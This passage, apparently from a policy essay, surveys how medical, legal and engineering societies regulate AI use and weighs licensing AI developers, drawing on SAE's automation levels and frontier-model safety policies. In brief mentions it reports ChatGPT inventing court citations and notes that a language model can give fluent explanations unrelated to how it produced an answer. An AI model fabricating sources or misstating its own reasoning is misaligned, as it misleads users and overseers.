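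That is a bigger concession than the AMA's public statements suggest. In June its delegates wanted every autonomous tool to work under the treating physician's direction. By October it had a framework for deciding which clinical functions AI might take over. A second document, published on 29 October, divides liability according to who had the authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. Developers would answer for design, hospitals for how they deploy the tool, and doctors for the judgement they could meaningfully exercise. This is more favourable to doctors than the ACR's formula, and probably fairer, but a harmed patient might have to sue three parties that blame one another.

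The AMA adopted a new policy at its November meeting and announced it under the headline *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. In a press release, it added that nobody should call AI "doctor".

### Does a doctor's check make patients safer?

The societies argue first that AI makes mistakes a doctor would notice at once. Avani Patel, a Mississippi physician, told the June meeting about a program that diagnosed diabetes after mistaking a patient's haemoglobin level, 11.2, for a result on HbA1c, a blood sugar test with a similar name. Leanna Knight, a trainee from Rhode Island, worried that poor communities would get algorithms while richer ones kept their doctors. Both fears are reasonable, but neither speaker had figures to support them. Knight also reminded the room of the "huge sacrifices" doctors had made to qualify, which explains why members care but does nothing for patients.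 The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, had taken a similar position in June 2024, that AI should support a doctor's decisions and not replace them, according to Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (2024).

In August 2026 the AMA published another framework on the physician's role, and the same week the journal JAMA carried the opposite argument. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) summarises both. The JAMA writers, including former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, argued that generative AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and chronic disease management. They expected autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030, and warned that keeping a human in the loop might make results worse. John Whyte, the AMA's chief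 executive, replied that medicine is "an art" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an emergency room to treat them with a language model.

Whyte's answer relies on intuition, while the critics can cite experiments. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let a random half of them use GPT-4, then a leading language model. The doctors with the model scored 76 per cent for their reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, which is no real difference. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who had it evidently set aside much of its good advice. There is also some evidence that skills fade. At four Polish centres, endoscopists who had become used to AI found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without it, down from 28.4 per cent before the AI arrived.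 The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so other changes may have contributed.

Written cases make the software look better than it is, because somebody has already examined the patient and recorded what matters. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this by asking about 1,300 members of the British public to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. The language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the full text. People who described the same scenario to a model in their own words did so in fewer than 35 per cent. The models were from 2024, and newer ones are better at asking questions, but the study shows how much depends on getting the facts from the patient.

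Regulators also settled the argument's supposedly hypothetical question long ago for one disease. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. In a trial in ordinary clinics it detected 87 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 91 per cent of healthy patients. The developer accepted liability for the software's errors, as the AMA's delegates would ask in 2019, and the AMA's own coding panel later gave the test a billing code. An exception for a narrow, well-tested task has therefore existed for most of the time the AMA has had an AI policy.

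Whether a doctor should check each decision therefore depends on the task, and researchers can test this by comparing doctors, AI, and the two together on the same kind of patient. The Swedish mammography trial made part of this comparison, showing that one radiologist with AI can replace two, but nobody has made it for most prescribing.

### Lawyers

The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' society, issued its main advice on generative AI in July 2024 as Formal Opinion 512. The opinion applies lawyers' existing duties and creates no new ones. A lawyer must understand the tool well enough to use it competently and must check its output, with the amount of checking depending on the task. A lawyer must also get a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a system that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement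 letter is not enough.

The bar association was unusually firm about fees. A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for time spent. If instructing the software takes 15 minutes and checking its draft takes an hour, the lawyer may charge for an hour and a quarter, even if the job used to take six hours. At $400 an hour, the bill falls from $2,400 to $500. A flat fee may also become unreasonable if AI has made the work much quicker. This advice costs members money, which is rare in documents from professional societies. The opinion also suggests that lawyers may one day have to use AI to be competent at some tasks, whereas the AMA has concentrated on protecting doctors who choose not to use it.

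The opinion is only advisory, but courts enforce its central point through rules much older than AI. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In July 2025 a judge in Alabama decided that fines were not working. She removed three lawyers from a case over false citations and referred them to the state bar. Several state bars have issued their own opinions, including Texas in February 2025.

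Lawyers have the easiest rule to enforce, because the opposing lawyer has every reason to check whether a cited case exists. Even so, by the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had logged well over 500 court decisions about material invented by AI in his public database, and the pace was rising. The rate per user may have fallen even as the total grew, because many more lawyers and unrepresented litigants were using the tools by then. Subtler faults are harder to check for, such as a real case that does not support the argument or a good argument that the software left out.

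State laws against practising law without a licence protect the lawyer's role far more than the opinion does. A company whose chatbot offers legal advice to the public can face action under those laws or under consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether its service was as good as a human lawyer's.

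### Engineers

A licensed professional engineer signs drawings by stamping them with a seal. State law lets engineers seal only work that they did themselves or that others did under their "responsible charge", usually defined as direct control and personal supervision. AI raises the question of whether an engineer can have responsible charge of a design that software produced.

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a hypothetical case in which an engineer used AI to draft a report and produce design drawings, then sealed the drawings after a quick look. The drawings had dimensions that didn't match and lacked safety features that local rules required. The board saw nothing wrong with using AI for the design, but it faulted the engineer for failing to review the drawings thoroughly and for putting a client's private information into a public tool without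 permission. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a similar policy in 2024, under which the engineer in responsible charge must be accountable because AI can't be.

A state board can suspend the licence of an engineer who seals work without proper review. Boards did so long before AI, usually when an engineer had sold their stamp to an unlicensed designer. But inspectors can see only the seal. They usually can't tell how long the engineer spent on the drawings, or whether the engineer would have caught an error, until something has failed.

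| Profession | What an outsider can check | What a member risks by ignoring the rule | What protects the member's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (ACR and SIIM) | Whether a facility has a governance group, an inventory and test results | Nothing yet, beyond going without the ARCH-AI designation | Only people who can read the scan unaided should use the AI |
| Doctors generally (AMA) | Very little about doctors themselves | Nothing | The "qualified human" is a physician, and AI can't hold a physician's licence |
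| Lawyers (American Bar Association) | Whether cited cases exist, and the hours billed | Fines, removal from the case, discipline by the state | Laws against unlicensed practice |
| Engineers (National Society of Professional Engineers) | Whether a licensed engineer sealed the drawings | Suspension or loss of the licence | Only a licensed engineer may seal |

Lawyers and engineers have stronger enforcement than radiologists, which the state established decades before AI. Radiologists have the better procedure, because the American College of Radiology (ACR) gives detailed instructions on how to test a tool before relying on it. Engineers must review what their software produces, but their societies have written nothing as detailed about testing it beforehand.

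### Rival rule makers in health care

Medical societies are competing with other bodies to write the rules for AI in hospitals. The most prominent newcomer is the Coalition for Health AI, which a group of universities and health systems started in 2021. By 2025 it had nearly 3,000 member organisations, including hospitals, start-ups, patient groups and large technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. It publishes guidance on good practice and a standard "model card", on which developers briefly summarise how they trained and tested a product. It also proposed a network of laboratories that would test health AI for developers and buyers.

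In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. It has seven elements, including a governance structure, monitoring, bias checks and confidential reporting of AI errors, and overlaps heavily with what the ACR adopted eight months later. The Joint Commission is a formidable rival because it accredits or certifies more than 22,000 health care organisations, and Medicare accepts its accreditation as proof that a hospital meets federal conditions. Professional societies, including the AMA and the American College of Physicians, helped found it in 1951. The AI guidance is voluntary, and the Joint Commission planned a voluntary certification to follow. If it moved the same items into its ordinary hospital standards, few hospitals could ignore them.

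Several Republican members of Congress complained in 2024 that the coalition's proposed laboratories could let large companies and hospital systems judge products that competed with their own. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, told Politico that the coalition did not speak for the government, and officials accused it of serving large established companies at the expense of start-ups. The coalition replied that its membership was open and that small companies and patient advocates had a say.

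The worry about the laboratories was reasonable, because a hospital system that sells its own AI has a reason to review a rival's slowly or harshly, much as McDonnell & Miller had a reason to want an unfavourable reading of the boiler code. But the critics produced no case of this happening, and the government had its own reasons for wanting fewer rules. In December 2025 the health department proposed to drop a requirement that vendors of medical record software disclose how they built and tested their predictive tools. The following month the FDA widened the range of decision-support software that can reach doctors without its review.

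Each of these steps leaves the hospital that buys the software with more checking to do and less information to start from, which makes the ACR's advice on local testing more important and harder to follow. The FDA is still involved, however. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI much as doctors are assessed, and in October the AMA responded by calling for oversight in proportion to risk.

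## Can the people who build AI be governed as a profession?

Nobody needs a licence to build an AI system, and no board can bar a developer who builds a dangerous one. Several researchers want to make AI development a profession modelled on medicine. That would be hard, because a licence has to rest on a test that predicts safe work. The main American computing society rejected licensing in 1999 because it said no such test existed for software. Texas licensed software engineers anyway, but only 81 people took the national exam in the five years after it was introduced in 2013. Technical societies have had more influence by writing definitions, above all the levels of driving automation, which lawmakers have used to decide what the law covers.

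### What holds doctors and engineers

Licensing boards and malpractice suits strongly influence doctors, partly because courts can enforce a doctor's fiduciary duty to put each patient's interests first. A medical licence also takes many years of training to earn, so doctors have a strong reason to avoid losing it.

American engineering licences began in Wyoming in 1907, after people without engineering training filed many permit applications, according to Texas Section ASCE's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*. In March 1937, a faulty gas connection caused an explosion that killed an estimated 298 people at a school in New London, Texas. The state legislature responded that year by barring anyone without a licence from practising engineering, according to SNAC's archival record *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*. The current law, *The Texas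 Engineering Practice Act*, still defines an engineer as a person with a licence.

In practice, licensing binds engineers less than the statute suggests. Many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, and few engineers outside civil engineering seek a licence. Governments oversee cars and aircraft mainly by regulating the product and the company that makes it. An AI developer at a large firm, whose work reaches millions of strangers, has more in common with a car designer than with a family doctor. This is the main reason to doubt that medicine is the right model.

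### Mittelstadt's four gaps

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance was misleading because AI development lacked medicine's common aim, professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and legal accountability.

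Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, but an AI developer works for a company whose first duty is to its shareholders, and the people its system scores or watches may not even be the company's customers. Medical ethics also developed through scandal. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt with doctors' conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules followed the Tuskegee study, in which officials left Black men with syphilis untreated.

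Methods are a problem because people can agree on a word and disagree about what it requires. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool would pick 60 men and 40 women. A tool that had to pick equal numbers, 50 of each, would reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. The developers of either tool could sincerely claim to have followed the principle of fairness.

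A developer also risks little by ignoring a code of ethics. The two largest societies in the field, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), can expel members, but expelled members can still work as programmers.

Mittelstadt's case is strongest on aims and methods. The lack of accountability reflects legislatures' choices rather than anything peculiar to AI, since doctors' accountability also comes from state boards and courts. He suggested first licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. But he also warned that focusing on unethical individuals diverts attention from unethical businesses, which weakens the case for his proposal.

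### The case for a licence

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, begin with a developer who finds that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the discrimination might make the product perform worse, and management can replace a developer who objects with someone more compliant, so most people in that position will keep quiet. Strümke and colleagues want every developer of medium- or high-risk AI to hold a licence, and national bodies to keep the registers and the professional code. An employer would then gain little by replacing an objector, because the replacement would have to follow the same code.

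This works only if nearly everyone on the register obeys. Suppose a company needs one developer's signature and can ask ten developers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one signs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the fear of losing the licence raises each developer's chance of refusing to 99 per cent, the chance that at least one signs falls to about 10 per cent. If the company can ask a hundred such developers, it rises to about 63 per cent. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that codes may have less effect than they expect, and that it is hard to define who counts as an AI developer.

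*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes licensing only the person who signs off on a system, which avoids part of that problem. This "AI Architect" would approve certain systems at set points in development and use, carry liability insurance and answer to a regulator who could strike them off. The architect's duty to the public would override the employer's instructions, as an in-house solicitor's does, and the law would protect an architect who refused to sign. Such insurance is already compulsory for 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions.

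*Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, 2020), an earlier version of the proposal, relied on the claim that a profession can amend its code quickly. Some can, but the American College of Radiology takes 24 months to complete a routine revision.

In a similar arrangement in aviation, the US regulator lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a congressional committee reported in 2020 that 39 per cent of these employees who answered an internal survey had perceived undue pressure. The case shows that a company can pressure the employees who approve its designs. It also supports the protection that NiFhaolain and colleagues want, because these employees had no professional regulator to protect their jobs.

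It is harder to say what the signature would certify. A structural engineer can check a drawing against a building code and well-tested formulas, but no calculation can yet show that a large language model will behave safely in situations its developers never tested.

### The software licence that few people wanted

Texas faced the same difficulty with ordinary software. In June 1998 it became the first state to license software engineers, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (1999). The licence allowed them to call themselves engineers in public and offer consulting services. Wittliff (2012) recalls in *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers* that Don Bagert was the first licensee and that the board licensed more than 60 others based on their experience.

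The Texas board asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help design an exam. The ACM set up an advisory panel in March 1999, and in May its council voted against licensing as "premature", according to ACM (2002). *Not Now, Not Like This*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the reasons. Texas officials told the panel that they wanted licences to assure public safety. The panel concluded that no existing test could do this, because "we do not have building codes for programs". A licence would therefore give the public false confidence. The panel also noted that the Texas scheme covered consultants but not employees of the companies that made safety-critical systems, where most of the danger lay.

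The council also suspected the engineers' motives. Bodies that depend on licensing fees were attracting fewer traditional engineers, and software offered them a growing market. In Canada, two engineering bodies had sued a university for offering a software engineering degree outside its engineering faculty. But the ACM also had an interest, since a compulsory licence could have shut some of its members out of consulting. Some panel members disagreed with the decision and argued that the ACM should help shape licensing because it was coming anyway.

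In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. It objected that all candidates for an engineering licence were tested on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with software. The ACM was probably right about the exam. Software engineers had no formula for the failure of a program like the one ASME's engineers had in 1914 for the pressure at which a boiler would burst.

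In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, two professors at the Houston university looked back on four years of licensing. They had opposed it from the start, partly because they feared that accreditation would stifle their teaching. They found that licensing had had "practically no effect", good or bad, and that no student had asked them about it.

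Supporters tried again with a national exam. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the IEEE and the Texas board began promoting it in 2007, and it was first given in April 2013. NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams, reported 81 candidates over the first five annual sittings, or about 16 a year, in a country with more than a million software developers. In April 2017 there were 15 first-time candidates, against 317 in chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). For April 2018, NCEES counted 19 registered candidates and NSPE counted 17 approved ones, perhaps because the counts came from different stages of the process. NCEES dropped the exam after the April 2019 sitting.

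One obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, for which many software engineers had no preparation, according to IEEE-USA InSight. More importantly, hardly anyone needed the licence. Employers had resisted it, and Wittliff wrote that its backers never meant to change the exemptions for engineers in industry. Tim Miller of NCEES said that it was hard to attract candidates if state boards weren't regulating the work. The low numbers therefore show only that developers won't volunteer for a licence, not that a compulsory one would fail. Canada has gone further by reserving the title "software engineer" in every province and territory, but NiFhaolain and colleagues note that the rules on the work itself vary, and regulators have struggled to distinguish it from ordinary software development.

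### Do codes of ethics change decisions?

The ACM instead relied on a code of ethics, which it rewrote in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The new code asks members to make the public good their central concern and to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently or not deploy the system. Read strictly, this would rule out much of what AI companies release.

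In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues tested whether the ACM's code of ethics affects decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short ethical dilemmas from software work, and told some of them to consider the code. They found no evidence that the code influenced decisions, a result cited in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022). The study was fairly small, and if half of the 168 participants saw the code, a single yes-or-no question would reliably reveal only a shift of about 20 percentage points or more. Reading a code once is also a weak test of a document meant to shape a career.

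Evidence from other occupations suggests that a code needs enforcement to change behaviour. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that simply having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Most of that research compares workplaces or asks employees about themselves, so the link may only reflect that well-run firms are more likely to enforce their codes. Still, the finding is consistent with the ACM result, and it gives little reason to expect an unenforced code for AI developers to do much.

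### The IEEE's standards for ethical design

The IEEE tried to close Mittelstadt's gap between principles and practice with a series of standards numbered from 7000. Volunteers began the first in 2016 and published it in 2021. It describes a process in which a design team identifies the people a system will affect, asks them what they value, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can build and trace. A team designing a care-home robot might turn "privacy" into a rule that the camera switches off in bedrooms.

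Other standards in the series cover transparency, data privacy and algorithmic bias. The transparency standard sets numbered levels for different audiences, such as users and accident investigators. At a higher level, a user can ask a robot why it has just done something and get an answer. This ability is much easier to test than a promise to be transparent, although a language model can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it produced its answer.

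The IEEE also runs a certification scheme, CertifAIEd, which assesses products against criteria for accountability, transparency, bias and privacy. The scheme also trains and certifies assessors. Both the standards and the scheme are voluntary. They measure process, and there seems to be no study of whether certified products harm fewer people. No leading AI company seems to have built the safety policy for its main models around either.

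### SAE's levels of driving automation

SAE International, a society of more than 128,000 engineers and technical experts in the vehicle and aerospace industries, has had far more influence with a document that sets no requirements. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, sorts driving features by how they divide the work between person and machine.

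| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Person in the car, when alerted |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System |
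| 5: Full automation | System | System | System |

Features at levels 1 to 4 work only in certain conditions, such as on motorways or in one city, while a level 5 feature would work anywhere a typical driver could drive. The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so the same car could have level 1 cruise control, level 2 steering on motorways and level 4 parking.

An SAE committee issued the first version in January 2014. The committee largely adopted five levels that BASt, a German government institute, had already published, and added a sixth. Since 2018, SAE has revised the document with the International Organization for Standardization. The document describes the levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative", and the manufacturer decides which level a feature has.

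Governments adopted the levels regardless. The US transport department used them in its federal policy on automated vehicles, which led Heavy Duty Trucking to call J3016 the de facto global standard. California's rules on autonomous vehicles incorporate J3016 by reference and apply only to level 3 and above. Because the manufacturer assigns the level, the manufacturer can also influence whether those rules apply. California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report how often a human had to take over. Tesla told the state that the system it sold as "Full Self-Driving" was level 2, so this requirement did not cover the cars its customers drove.

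Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, argue that the levels of driving automation are themselves dangerous. At level 2 the system steers and brakes while the driver watches for anything it misses. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine attentively for long. Drivers lose track of the situation, then have to take full control at the worst moment. Canellas and Haga cite the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a motorway barrier in California in March 2018. Tesla blamed his inattention, but they argue that the design made it foreseeable.

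SAE's defenders can reply that its levels of driving automation are only a vocabulary and don't determine how cars are designed. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) calls the levels a very solid basis and recommends improving them, though it finds level 3 confusing. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) credits them with giving engineers common terms, but SAE published that report itself. Even *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024), which criticises the levels as unclear to end users, keeps them as part of its own scheme.

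There is good evidence that the levels confuse the public. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues surveyed consumers for *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation* and found that they could best tell apart the extremes. The researchers suggested just two categories, "driving" and "riding". Bryan Reimer told WardsAuto that the levels were "created by engineers for engineers". But the survey doesn't show that the levels cause crashes, and few drivers ever consult J3016. They are more likely to know the product's name. *What's in a name?* found that the names of level 2 systems affected how drivers thought they could use them, and that "Autopilot" had the strongest effect. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was misleading.

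Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 does not use the levels of driving automation. Either a feature can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, or the person at the wheel is still the driver. The government decides which applies. If it authorises the feature, a company is responsible for how the car drives while the feature is on. Manufacturers therefore can't choose their own category, and the Act's two categories are close to those Seppelt and colleagues proposed.

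### Who sets the rules for the most advanced models

Professional societies have almost no formal role in governing the most powerful AI models. Developers write most of the detailed rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add if a model acquires them. These policies contain more specific commitments than the ACM's code, but each company can change its own. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its policy that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Outsiders cannot vote on such a change or appeal it, though ANSI's rules give both rights to people with a direct interest in a standard.

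Governments have begun to make some AI safety practices compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and independent experts have written a code of practice that explains how they can comply. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Congress has passed no comparable law, so the federal government relies on agreements with developers and on its existing powers.

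Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and non-profit organisations such as METR, do much of the testing of AI models, before or after release. They usually need the developer to agree to give them access. The body closest to a standards committee for these models is the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association that the leading developers founded in 2023.

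Individual members of the ACM and the IEEE work in all of these places, and their societies publish much of the research that the rules draw on. California's law also gives societies a possible role, because it requires developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. If a society published a good standard for testing models, that standard could therefore gain some legal weight without a new statute.

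The same law partly resolves the dilemma that Strümke and colleagues described. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the gravest risks if they report a danger to the authorities. This gives some developers part of the protection that a profession would offer, without a licence or a register. But the law does not cover other employees, and it does not protect those it covers if they refuse to work on the model.
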